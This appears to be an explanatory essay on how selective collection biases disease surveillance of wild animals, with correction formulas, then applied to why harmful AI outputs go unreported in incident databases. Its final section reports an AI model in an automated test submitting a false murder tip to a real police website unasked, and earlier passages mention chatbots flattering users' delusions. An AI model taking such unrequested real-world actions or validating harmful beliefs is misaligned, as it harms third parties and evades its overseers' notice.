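λ(t, s) = h(t, s) + e*(t, s)

The first part, h, covers outbreaks whose source lies outside the local chain of infection, and it contains the offset. The second part, e*, covers spread from earlier outbreaks and shrinks with distance and time. Most outbreaks fitted the second part, which is consistent with frogs carrying the virus from pond to pond. But outbreaks of the first kind were more frequent where more people lived, even after correcting for effort. Price and colleagues concluded that people were also spreading the virus, for example by moving frogs or water plants.

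This conclusion assumes that both kinds of death are equally likely to be reported. Price and colleagues warn that media appeals could have changed the balance, and mention a large campaign in London and the South-East in the early 1990s. If an appeal showed pictures of frogs with red sores, it might triple the positive reports but only double the negative ones. Ranavirus would then seem to have become 50% more common even if the number of outbreaks had stayed the same.

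They tested whether people in crowded areas were simply more likely to report sick frogs. If so, population density should be linked to both parts of the model, h and e*, because reporting affects every outbreak. If people were instead carrying the virus over long distances, only h should rise with density. When they allowed population density to affect both parts, they found no sign of an effect on e* (p = 0.87), which makes a reporting bias linked to density less likely. The test would not necessarily detect a campaign that changed what people reported for a year or two.

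Frog deaths from other causes must also be about equally common everywhere. If a hard winter killed many frogs in one district, negative reports would rise and ranavirus would look rarer there. Even when every assumption holds, the method can show only how common ranavirus is in one district relative to another, such as twice as common. To estimate how many ponds have it, someone must also measure how often frogs die of other causes.

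### Dead birds that nobody tested

Testing is also uneven. When bird flu reached Canada, agencies received so many carcasses that they had to choose which to test based on staff, laboratory capacity and money (Giacinti, Signore and colleagues, 2024, *Avian influenza viruses in wild birds in Canada*). In the Netherlands, authorities stop testing a species in a region once it has recently tested positive there. This saves money, but the number of confirmed cases can then level off while birds keep dying.

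One solution is to assume that untested birds died of the same thing as tested ones. *Wild bird mass mortalities in eastern Canada* (Avery-Gomm, Barychka and colleagues, 2024) does this with reports of 47,580 sick and dead birds from April to September 2022. It attributes a death to bird flu if any sick or dead bird of that species tested positive in the region, unless the bird itself tested negative or clearly died of something else. This rule attributes 44,226 deaths to bird flu, including some birds that would have died anyway, which matters more for some species than others. More than 25,000 of the deaths were of northern gannets, and nobody reported any other major cause of death that summer. For American crows, ordinary mortality could be a large share of the 99 deaths.

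Another solution is the Dutch model, which gives every untested bird a probability of having bird flu. But in its final test, it detected only 47% of the outbreaks and wrongly flagged 21% of the comparisons. If 100 of 1,000 dead birds had bird flu and the model performed equally well on them, it would flag 47 of the infected birds and 189 of the others, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. Petie and colleagues suggest using the model to decide where to test, and it is better suited to that than to replacing the tests.

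### Removing duplicates

More observers also create more double counting, since two people who walk the same beach may report the same gannet. The Canadian reports came from government staff, universities, wildlife websites and members of the public, and nothing in them showed which records described the same bird. Avery-Gomm and colleagues treated two records as duplicates if they were for the same species and within one kilometre and one day of each other, and kept the record with more birds. If a walker reported 12 dead gannets on Monday and a town employee reported 15 nearby on Tuesday, the total would be 15, not 27. They kept both records if the same person had sent both to the same recipient, because someone surveying a long beach will report many carcasses close together.

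This rule reduced the total from 44,226 to 40,391, or by about 9%. They also tried other limits:

| Maximum time between reports | Within 1 km | Within 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 41,616 | 40,771 |
| 1 day | 40,391 | 39,561 |
| 5 days | 39,344 | 38,675 |

The time limit matters more than the distance, and the right limit cannot be determined from the reports alone. A five-day limit deletes real deaths if the tide brings in new carcasses every day, but a one-day limit leaves duplicates in if people often report a bird several days after someone else did. Avery-Gomm and colleagues settled on one day and one kilometre after consulting experts. The choice of limits can change the total by about 2,900, whereas revisions to the study changed it by about 600 from the 40,966 in an earlier version. Both changes are small compared with the number of deaths that nobody reported. For Britain's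 great skuas, the census suggested three to six deaths for each one on record.

Caliendo and colleagues used almost the opposite rule for the Netherlands, where people could report dead birds on four websites. They removed repeated entries from the same observer for the same species, date and place, but if two walkers reported the same goose, both reports stayed. The surveyors on the Dutch coast avoid double counting by marking each carcass they count.

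### Would anyone have found the disease?

Like the carcass formula, these corrections give zero when there are no positive reports, whether the disease is absent or has been missed. Veterinary authorities can use a scenario tree to investigate which is true. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes this as the current reference method. The tree divides the animals into groups, such as young and old, and lists every step from infection to a confirmed test for each group. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance that surveillance detects an infected animal in that group.

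*Sensitivity of Bovine Tuberculosis Surveillance in Wildlife in France* applies the method to boar, deer and badgers. One branch covers adult boar shot by trained hunters in high-risk areas. An infected boar's most likely chance of having visible organ damage is 50%. If it does, the hunter has an 80% chance of noticing the damage and asking for a test. The local laboratory uses two tests, which miss about 49% and 26% of infected samples. If their errors are independent, both tests miss about 13% of infected samples. A national laboratory confirms 90% of the infected samples that at least one test detects, so the laboratories together detect about 79%. The chance of detecting an infected boar in this branch is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.79, or about 32%. An untrained hunter in a low-risk area has a 10% chance of noticing the damage and asking for a test, which lowers the overall chance of detection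 to about 4%.

Even a small chance per animal can add up. If surveillance detects each infected animal with probability d, it misses one with probability 1 − d and misses all n of them with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d = 0.02 and 100 animals are infected, the chance of missing them all is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so surveillance has about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

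The French calculation uses the same formula, but n includes healthy animals too, so the chance per animal must also include the chance that it is infected. That comes from the design prevalence, the level of infection that the authorities want to be able to detect, which is 3% in high-risk areas. For 100 boar in such an area, the results are:

| Source of boar | Chance of a detection per boar | Chance of at least one detection in 100 |
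|---|---|---|
| Planned sampling | 1.81% | 84% |
| Hunting, trained hunters | 0.94% | 61% |
| Hunting, untrained hunters | 0.61% | 46% |
| Found dead or dying | 0.15% | 13% |

Planned sampling does best per animal because the laboratory tests every boar sampled, even if nobody has noticed anything wrong with it. But hunters inspect far more animals. If trained hunters inspected 500 boar instead of 100, they would have a 99% chance of finding the disease. Dead boar, the best source for swine fever, are the worst for tuberculosis. The 0.15% figure includes the chance that nobody finds or collects the body, and tuberculosis is a chronic disease that does not quickly kill large numbers of boar.

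These percentages are less exact than they look. Many of the probabilities, including those for the hunters, come from a questionnaire sent to 16 French experts, who could revise their answers after seeing the group's results. The experts could not agree on some steps. For example, the model used a range of 0 to 100% for the chance that an untrained hunter in a high-risk area notices the disease in a boar. As a result, the 46% in the table has an uncertainty range of 3% to 72%.

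The formula also assumes that each infected animal is detected independently of the others, which fails if the infected animals live together. If hunters detect 4% of infected boar in one valley and nobody hunts in another, the average is still 2%. But if all 100 infected boar live in one valley, with either valley equally likely, the chance of finding at least one falls from 87% to about 49%.

If surveillance finds no cases, authorities can be more confident that the disease is absent. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance of no infection and a 50% chance of 100 infected animals. If a year of surveillance has an 87% chance of detecting an outbreak of that size, a year without a case raises the probability of no infection to about 88%. The result depends on their starting belief and the assumed number of infected animals, since a smaller outbreak would be easier to miss.

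A scenario tree is therefore used to assess whether a disease is present. It cannot estimate prevalence, because the calculation assumes a prevalence from the start. Finding the disease does not reveal its prevalence either. With d = 0.02, surveillance would almost certainly find at least one case among 500 infected animals, but it would probably find one among 100 as well. The number of cases found is more informative, because 500 infected animals should produce about ten detections and 100 only about two. But converting that number into a prevalence requires an accurate value of d, as it does with carcass counts.

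## Why is infection commoner in tested carcasses than in living animals?

Correcting for search effort is enough only if infected and healthy animals are equally likely to reach the laboratory. They usually aren't, for two reasons. First, a lethal disease kills the animals it infects, so they make up a larger share of the dead than of the living. This mortality effect would exist even if people collected every carcass. Second, people tend to pick up animals that look diseased and to search where they know a disease is spreading. This collection bias also affects samples of living animals, because a hunter may be more likely to shoot a fox that staggers than one that runs away.

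The two causes need different corrections. Collecting carcasses at random would remove the collection bias, but infection would still be more common in carcasses than in living animals.

### Foxes in north-eastern Italy

Distemper, a viral disease of dogs and their relatives, began spreading among red foxes in north-eastern Italy in 2006, and rabies followed in 2008. At first, laboratories mostly tested foxes that hunters and forest rangers had found dead. In late 2009, after rabies reached the province of Belluno, surveillance became mandatory and covered hunted foxes too. Teams also culled foxes to check whether vaccine baits were working. Nouvellet, Donnelly and colleagues (2013), in *Rabies and Canine Distemper Virus Epidemics in the Red Fox Population*, used this change from passive to active surveillance to measure how biased the earlier collection had been.

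Their epidemic model divides foxes into four groups: those that can catch distemper, are incubating it, are infectious or have recovered. It assumes that foxes incubate the virus for ten days and are infectious for another ten, and that half of them die. These assumptions come mainly from research on dogs. The model then calculates what share of living foxes and what share of dead foxes should test positive in each quarter from 2006 to 2010. The proportion of samples that came from dead foxes ranged from 0% to 100% across quarters, so the model weights the two shares by each quarter's mix of samples.

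Nouvellet and colleagues used maximum likelihood to estimate how fast distemper spread, when the epidemic began and how strongly people had favoured diseased foxes. This method finds the values that make the actual test results most probable. With passive surveillance alone, this would have been difficult, because many positive foxes could mean either a large epidemic or a strong preference for diseased animals. But 70% of the distemper samples came from 2010, when the researchers assumed there was no such preference. They could use these samples to estimate the size of the epidemic, and then calculate how many positives to expect in the earlier samples.

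The earlier samples contained far more positives than that, which implies that a fox with distemper was 9.6 times as likely to enter the data as a fox without it (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 11.7). This number, the selection ratio (z), measures only the collection bias here, because the model had already allowed for the mortality effect.

The mortality effect appears in the model's estimates for the peak of the epidemic, in late 2007 and early 2008, when 29% of dead foxes were infected, compared with under 4% of living ones.

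As a rough calculation, suppose that 40 of 1,000 foxes have distemper. The infection lasts 20 days and kills half of them, so it kills about one fox a day. The model assumes one birth per fox per year, and in a stable population deaths match births, so other causes kill about 2.7 foxes a day. About 0.1 of those 2.7 also carry the virus. In total, 1.1 of the 3.7 foxes that die each day are infected, or about 30%, compared with 4% of the living, even before anyone selects which carcasses to collect.

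Rabies shows the same effect. It kills nearly every fox it infects, and the model estimates that 11% of dead foxes and under 1% of living ones were infected in the first half of 2010. Nouvellet and colleagues included no collection bias for rabies.

### How reliable is the 9.6?

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the samples, not errors in assumptions such as the share of infected foxes that die. The 50% used for that share came from dogs, and distemper killed 80% of the foxes in one outbreak on a fox farm. Using 80% raises the rough calculation of infection among the dead from 30% to about 39%. Nouvellet and colleagues did vary the assumed number of foxes per square kilometre, and the estimate of z changed little.

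The 9.6 reflects more than a preference for sick-looking foxes. Nouvellet and colleagues suggest that hunters and gamekeepers were keener to send in foxes where the disease was common. Their model treats the whole region as one population, so it cannot separate the effect of getting most samples from infected valleys from the effect of people picking foxes with symptoms. If the samples from 2010 still contained too many diseased foxes, the true bias in the earlier years was larger than 9.6.

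The model also fits the field results only roughly. Over the whole period, it predicted distemper in 15% of dead foxes and 2% of living ones, but laboratories found it in 10% and 4%. For rabies, it predicted 10% and 1%, and laboratories found 10% and 4%. Nouvellet and colleagues call this reasonable agreement, but for both diseases the gap between dead and living foxes was much smaller than predicted. One possible reason is that people killed a few foxes that showed signs of brain disease, which would raise the infection rate among foxes that had not been found dead.

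### Turning positivity into prevalence

Once z is known, converting positivity into prevalence takes one line of algebra. Suppose a population has N animals and a share p of them is infected. Each uninfected animal has a probability s of entering the data, and each infected animal has a probability of z × s. The expected numbers are then:

positive tests = z × s × p × N

negative tests = s × (1 − p) × N

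Dividing the positive tests by all tests gives the positivity, q. Both s and N appear in every term, so they cancel:

q = zp ÷ (zp + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives the inverse:

p = q ÷ (q + z(1 − q))

If z is 1, positivity equals prevalence. The formula does not require an estimate of how many animals people missed, because s cancels out. It would also apply to reported chatbot conversations if someone could measure z for them.

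If 30% of the foxes in a sample test positive and z is 9.6, the prevalence is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 9.6 × 0.7), or about 4.3%. The two ends of the confidence interval for z give 3.5% and 5.0%.

If all the foxes in the sample were carcasses, the 4.3% prevalence is the share of all dead foxes that were infected. Estimating prevalence among living foxes requires a second correction, for the mortality effect. Infection in 29% of the dead and 4% of the living corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9.8, which is close to 9.6 only by coincidence. Applying the formula again with 9.8 gives a prevalence of about 0.5% among living foxes. Correcting only for the collection bias would therefore overestimate infection in the living population almost tenfold.

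The two ratios multiply, so an infected living fox was about 94 times as likely as an uninfected one to become a tested carcass. The table shows how this affects the share of carcasses testing positive at the peak of the epidemic, assuming 4% of living foxes were infected.

| | Sample of living foxes | Sample of dead foxes |
|---|---|---|
| No collection bias | 4% | 29% |
| Infected foxes 9.6 times likelier to be collected | 29% | 80% |

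Both cases give 29%, for different reasons, so a laboratory with only the test results could not tell whether it had an unbiased sample of carcasses or a biased sample of living foxes.

A high selection ratio also makes changes in prevalence harder to detect. If prevalence among living foxes doubled from 4% to 8%, positivity among the sampled carcasses would rise only from 80% to 89%. Even so, Nouvellet and colleagues point out that carcasses can be easier to obtain than trapped animals, and that each sample can provide more information about the disease because more of the carcasses are infected. Estimating prevalence among living animals from carcasses still requires knowing how quickly the disease kills.

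### Wild boar in Catalonia

During the swine fever outbreak in Catalonia, passive and active surveillance ran over the same three months, from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the wild boar tested, 28.2% were positive in passive surveillance and 0.9% in active surveillance. Aguilar and colleagues decline to treat either figure as the prevalence among wild boar.

If the active sample were representative, it would give a value for z. Passive surveillance found 194 positive boar and 493 negative, or 0.39 positives per negative. Active surveillance found 7 positive and 789 negative, or 0.0089 positives per negative. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a z of about 44, or 43 from the rounded percentages. Aguilar and colleagues report a different quantity, the passive sample's positivity divided by the active sample's, which is 32. Because the active sample has only seven positive boar,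 chance alone leaves a range of roughly 21 to 95 for z.

However, the active sample may well be unrepresentative. Teams caught boar in nets and cages, shot them along set routes, and removed them from towns where they endangered people. They chose the places to suit the outbreak response and did much of the sampling in and around the infected area. If they trapped mostly near known cases, 0.9% is too high for Catalonia as a whole. But a very sick boar may not walk into a baited cage, in which case 0.9% is too low for the area where they trapped. If 2% of living boar there were infected, z would be about 19 instead of 44.

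The two samples also cover different times. Testing a trapped boar shows whether it was infected that day. The median delay between a boar's estimated death and the discovery of its carcass was four days, but the longest was 82, so some of the positive carcasses came from earlier in the outbreak.

Passive surveillance includes boar from different sources. The table compares each source with the active sample, again assuming the active sample is representative.

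| How the boar reached the laboratory | Positivity | Implied z |
|---|---|---|
| Carcass or remains found in the field | 46.8% | 99 |
| Shot because it seemed ill or behaved oddly | 13.2% | 17 |
| Road or railway collision | 1.6% | 1.8 |

These categories help to separate the two effects. Boar shot on suspicion were still alive, so their high positivity comes from people choosing animals that seemed ill. There were few such boar, so the estimate is uncertain (confidence interval 5.8% to 27.3%). Trains and cars kill boar whether or not they are infected, and positivity among those boar was close to that of the active sample. Carcasses in the field show the mortality effect most strongly, since swine fever kills most of the boar it infects. Their positivity also reflects some collection bias, because teams with dogs searched hardest around known cases.

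About a third of the boar in the passive sample came from collisions. Without them, more than 40% of the sample would be positive. The Sardinian researchers who count collisions as active surveillance would therefore get a higher selection ratio from the same animals, because moving the collisions to the active sample raises z from 44 to around 70.

### Dead birds across Europe

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compiles bird flu tests from about 30 countries. Cortiñas Abrahantes, Aznar and colleagues (2025) write in *Avian influenza annual report 2023* that the data on wild birds that were dead, injured or sick serve to detect disease and "cannot be used to estimate prevalence within source populations".

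Their results show how large the error could be. In 2023, 24.4% of birds found dead carried a bird flu virus, compared with 2.2% of live birds without signs of disease. The gap depends heavily on how dangerous the virus is. Highly pathogenic viruses, which cause severe disease and death in chickens, killed many wild birds in these years, while low pathogenic viruses cause mild or no illness in chickens.

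| Type of virus | Found dead (32,756 birds) | Alive without signs (15,135 birds) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly pathogenic | 19.9% | 0.3% |
| Low pathogenic or unclassified | 4.5% | 1.9% |

If the two groups of birds were otherwise alike, z would be about 77 for the highly pathogenic viruses and 2.5 for the others. The mortality effect predicts this difference, because a virus that rarely kills does little to increase the share of infected birds among the dead. But the groups were not alike. Italy supplied more than half of the birds from active surveillance, and countries do not have to report such sampling to EFSA. A selection ratio from this table would therefore partly measure differences between countries and species.

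Cortiñas Abrahantes, Aznar and colleagues (2025) are slightly more open to estimates. In *Avian Influenza annual report 2024*, they discuss risk-based surveillance, in which countries sample where they consider infection most likely or most dangerous. They write that such data cannot be used to estimate prevalence without considering the design of each national plan. This suggests that someone who knew how a country chose its birds might be able to correct for that selection.

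Positivity cannot be converted to prevalence when only positive results are reported. In the 2024 poultry data, all 16 German farm visits with tests for the virus itself were positive for highly pathogenic bird flu, because Germany had submitted only its positive results from these tests. Positivity would have been 100% whether one farm in ten or one in ten thousand was infected. Since an uninfected farm had no chance of entering the table, z is infinite and the inverse formula cannot give a prevalence.

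### When infected animals are missing from the sample

Carcasses can also make an infection look rarer than it is. Sel, Moroni and colleagues (2026), in *Host-Specific Circulation and Molecular Diversity of Babesia, Hepatozoon and Bartonella Species*, tested foxes, wolves, badgers and other carnivores that people had found dead in north-western Italy. Of 503 animals tested for tick-borne parasites, 39.2% were positive. Sel and colleagues warn that such a sample may overestimate the prevalence of infections that cause illness or death, but underestimate the prevalence of those that occur mostly in apparently healthy animals. In the second case, z is below 1. If z were 0.5, an infection in 20% of the living population would appear in only 11% of the sample.

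Predators can have a similar effect by eating the tissue needed for testing. Chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease of deer, can last up to two years. Infected deer may lose their fear and some of their coordination, which makes them easier for a mountain lion to catch. Laboratories need tissue from a dead deer's brain, tonsils or lymph nodes to test it, and predators and scavengers often eat or scatter these before anyone finds the carcass.

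Between 2003 and 2005, biologists in Wind Cave National Park in South Dakota put radio collars on 74 deer, and 28 of the deer died. Coyotes and mountain lions killed ten, and only five of those carcasses could still provide a sample. Deer killed by hunters or vehicles were more likely to provide one. The laboratory could test 19 of the 28 dead deer, and eight of those 19 (42%) tested positive.

That 42% is itself inflated, because park officers had killed four of the eight positives after a positive tonsil test at capture. Without those four, 4 of 15 deer tested positive, or 27%. Nobody knows how many of the nine untestable deer were infected, so the share among the 24 remaining deaths could be anywhere from 17%, if none were, to 54%, if all were.

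Even 17% is three times the 5.6% that biologists found when they tested living deer at capture. The mortality effect probably explains part of this difference, but the deer that died had also had time to become infected after capture. Predators can therefore keep infected deer from being tested even where infection is more common among the tested dead than among the living.

The selection formula can describe this loss too. Suppose that 100 deer die in a winter and 40 of them are infected. Predators kill 30 of the infected deer and 20 of the uninfected ones, and leave a usable sample in half of the carcasses from each group. All the other carcasses are testable. The laboratory receives 25 infected deer and 50 uninfected ones, so positivity is 33%, although 40% of the dead deer were infected. In this example, z is 0.75. An agency that used 9.6, the value for the Italian foxes, would conclude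 that only 5% of the dead deer had been infected.

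## Which harmful AI outputs never become reports?

Harmful AI outputs that nobody reports are missing from databases of user reports, just as deer eaten by mountain lions are missing from laboratory test results. Correcting for the missing cases requires some idea of which kinds are missing. For AI, that depends on who submits reports through each channel and what they have to notice before they can report it.

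### Who fills each channel

Most chatbots have buttons for rating an answer, and users also send complaints directly to developers. Only the developer sees this feedback unless it chooses to publish it. The two main public databases consist mostly of news stories, so they depend on journalists. Where the law requires reports, companies write them.

| Channel | Who supplies the reports | Who can read them |
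|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons and complaints | Users | The developer |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news stories | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | Software that sorts news stories | Anyone |
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide or deploy certain AI systems | Authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Authorities |

Contributors to the AI Incident Database also submit court filings, academic articles and social media posts. Some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to find stories in other languages, which is closer to active surveillance than waiting for an article to appear. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

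Part of that difference comes from double counting. The monitor processes news in rolling four-day windows, so it can record the same event as separate incidents when articles about it appear more than four days apart. If a family sues a chatbot company months after a death, the monitor may count the lawsuit as a new incident. It can therefore count a famous case several times, though it misses most other cases.

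Legal duties to report AI incidents were narrow when Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them in May 2026. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities if their systems are ones the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office if the EU considers their models a systemic risk. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

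California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires reports only of harm on a catastrophic scale, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and it does not require anyone to publish them. A similar law takes effect in New York in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. These laws probably would not require anyone to report a chatbot that gradually persuades one man to stop seeing his friends.

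### Where cases drop out

A case can drop out at any of the six filters between a harm and a public database.

Before anyone can report a harm, somebody has to notice it. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees a single refusal, and only someone who can compare thousands of decisions can see the pattern. Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. It points out that such a conversation can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. That case became public because the boy died, but when a teenager only becomes more isolated, other people may have no reason to look at the conversations.

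A case fails at attribution when people notice the harm but don't realise that AI was involved. For example, a woman who sends money to a caller who sounds like her son may report a telephone fraud to her bank and the police without suspecting that software cloned his voice. The case then appears in fraud statistics but not in any AI database. People also make the opposite mistake and blame AI when nobody used it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents and found seven in which it was unclear whether anyone had used AI. Disputes over such cases can end in false accusations of dishonesty.

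Even when someone correctly blames a harm on AI, reporting it requires a record of what happened. In 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a live plug with a penny, and the BBC reported it. If a voice assistant says something similar to a child who is alone, and nobody saves the recording, the child's memory may be the only evidence. Storing every recording is not a simple way to remove this filter, because deleting recordings protects privacy. Jiao and colleagues also cite a 2023 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them.

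A harmful output is reported only if someone is willing to disclose it. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot to write a report and finds an invented figure in it has good reason to correct the figure and keep quiet. Li and colleagues expect people to conceal such unauthorised use at work and at universities, however common it is. Shame can also keep people from reporting harmful outputs in conversations about suicide or sex. Criminals do not disclose that they used AI, and people who ignore a scam message seldom have anything to report.

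At the capture stage, the story is public but the database does not pick it up. A Tamil-language local newspaper might report that a farming app recommended the wrong pesticide. If no contributor reads Tamil or searches for such stories, the AI Incident Database will not receive the story. The OECD monitor covers many languages, but its software still has to find the article and recognise the event as an AI incident.

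The last filter is a database's scope, which can leave out gradual harms. For example, illustrators may lose work over several years as clients switch to generated images. Li and colleagues note that such harms rarely appear in the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, because both define an incident as a single event. AIAAIC's definition also requires the event to be sudden.

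The chances of passing each filter multiply, as they do for carcasses. If 80% of one kind of harm gets through each of the six filters, about 26% will reach the database. If 40% of another kind gets through each filter, only about 0.4% will. Halving the chance at every filter therefore makes a harm 64 times less likely to appear.

### What companies disclose

Companies often know about failures that no outsider has noticed, so whether these failures are reported depends largely on companies' willingness to disclose them. One measure of that willingness is what companies disclose under US securities law, which requires those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI.

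In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents from the public databases with filings by the companies involved. Two language models labelled the type of risk in each incident and filing, and people checked samples of the labels. In half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

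Which risks the filings mentioned depended on who would bear the cost. They covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as self-driving car crashes and security flaws, but for 2% of disinformation and other harms to society at large. A crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, but few people can sue because news has become less reliable.

However, the 1.7% is not a general reporting rate. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law. All 1,901 incidents had also become public in some other way, so the figure does not measure how often companies disclose failures that only they know of. The comparison also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

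Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have invited developers and deployers to respond publicly to incidents and have marked the responses they find. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents have a response. These incidents were also already in the news, where a company has less to lose by speaking.

### Which harms get through

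Mengesha and colleagues think a case is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and harms an English speaker who has the means to complain. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. They give discrimination by an algorithm a moderate chance, because it may come out through a lawsuit, and give the lowest chance to slow, widely spread harm to poor people in places with little regulation.

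AI incident databases seem to overrepresent harms that make good news stories. Li and colleagues coded the causes and victims of 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Malicious use, mostly with deepfakes, contributed to 198 of the incidents, while hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56. It would be surprising if malicious use caused more than three times as many harms as hallucination, since every chatbot user can receive a false answer, but a deepfake of a politician makes a better news story.

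The false answers that reached the databases often had unusually attentive readers. In all but one of the hallucination incidents that Li and colleagues classed as harming human rights or civil liberties, someone had presented the false information in court. An opposing lawyer has a reason to check any precedent cited, and reporters can read the court's written record. If a tenant cites an invented precedent in a letter to her landlord, and he gives in or ignores her, probably nobody will look it up.

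The severity of recorded cases is also uncertain. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision was wrong, although the report did not establish that. Their figures therefore include harms that may not have occurred.

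### Who reports, and who comes to harm

In March 2025, the AI Incident Database held 4,743 reports about 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that a few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent only one. The most active submitters were current or former editors of the database. Their interests can shape the whole record, as the Dutch volunteer's interests shaped the record of dead birds.

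Each incident has between 1 and 58 reports, most of which are articles that somebody found in the media. The number of reports therefore mostly reflects how widely an incident was covered, not how many people complained or were affected. For example, a single article about a biased hiring system may concern thousands of applicants.

Reports usually come from people other than those harmed, who often never used the AI system. In most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, the harm fell on people or organisations that had not used the system. They include women whose faces appeared in fake pornography, and magazines that closed their submission portals because they received so many machine-written stories. Someone in a fake image has no conversation to rate and may not know which company's software produced the image. Collecting more feedback from users would still leave these victims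 out of the results.

By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which Li and colleagues cite, found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues see this as a difference between generative AI and older systems. Selective reporting could explain part of it. They also suspect that people over-report deepfakes, which mostly harm people other than the user.

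If 75% of recorded incidents harmed outsiders, but such incidents were ten times as likely to enter the databases as incidents that harmed users, then by the formula for converting positivity into prevalence, outsiders would be the victims in only 23% of all incidents. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so we can't tell from the databases whether generative AI mainly harms its users or other people.

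Children are even less likely to report harm themselves. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Every incident came through a third party, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone bringing a lawsuit, and none includes a child's own account. In 112 incidents, the available reports lacked the detail needed to classify the harm to the individual child.

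About a third of the incidents (447) involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, but the pictures circulated, and adults who saw them could recognise the harm at once. A child's dependence on a chatbot companion produces no such picture, and the child may enjoy the conversations while the parents may never read them. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that sexualised images are more common than dependence.

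They did not record which kind of third party uncovered each case. If most came from investigative journalists, the number of known cases would depend heavily on how many newsrooms could afford to investigate. Jiao and colleagues note that there is no mandatory reporting channel specifically for incidents involving children.

### How often do users report harm?

There appears to be no good published measurement of how often people report the harmful AI answers they receive. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many people experienced a harm and how many of them told the developer or anyone else. The available surveys mostly measure use. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025, in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another, from spring 2025, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions.

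Knowing the share of all conversations that receive feedback would also not be enough to estimate the share of harmful ones that do. Suppose users give a negative rating to 1% of a million conversations, and 1,000 of the million are harmful. The 10,000 negatively rated conversations might include 500 of the harmful ones or only five. Most of the ratings could be complaints about slow or dull answers.

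Users may even like a harmful answer. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may be grateful to a chatbot that agrees. Mengesha and colleagues note that character chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, tend to validate what users think instead of challenging it. For this kind of harm, the reporting rate could be close to zero, and positive ratings could outnumber negative ones.

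A developer could better estimate the reporting rate by counting how many conversations that reviewers had independently judged harmful led to a complaint. This estimate would still cover only harms that reviewers could recognise from the text, so it could miss cases such as a user who followed bad advice and fell ill weeks later.

The closest existing figure is the rough estimate of one database case for every 670,000 harmful conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reflects the combined effect of all six filters, so it cannot show how many users complained to a company and how many said nothing. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that individual incident reports cannot measure harms this private, so surveys and data from the companies are needed.

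### A false tip with no user to report it

AI systems sometimes cause problems when no user is there to see them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases involving its Claude models. In one, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police use the website to collect information about unsolved murders.

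On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the Philadelphia police website, the model submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about a real murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited destructive submissions but not filling in forms.

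No user had asked for the tip, so nobody was waiting for an answer they could complain about. The police could have noticed the tip, but the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Even if a detective had read it, it would have looked like a false tip from a person, so it would have been detected but not attributed to an AI.

The police website and Anthropic's test logs both held a record of the tip throughout. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its own account two days later. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

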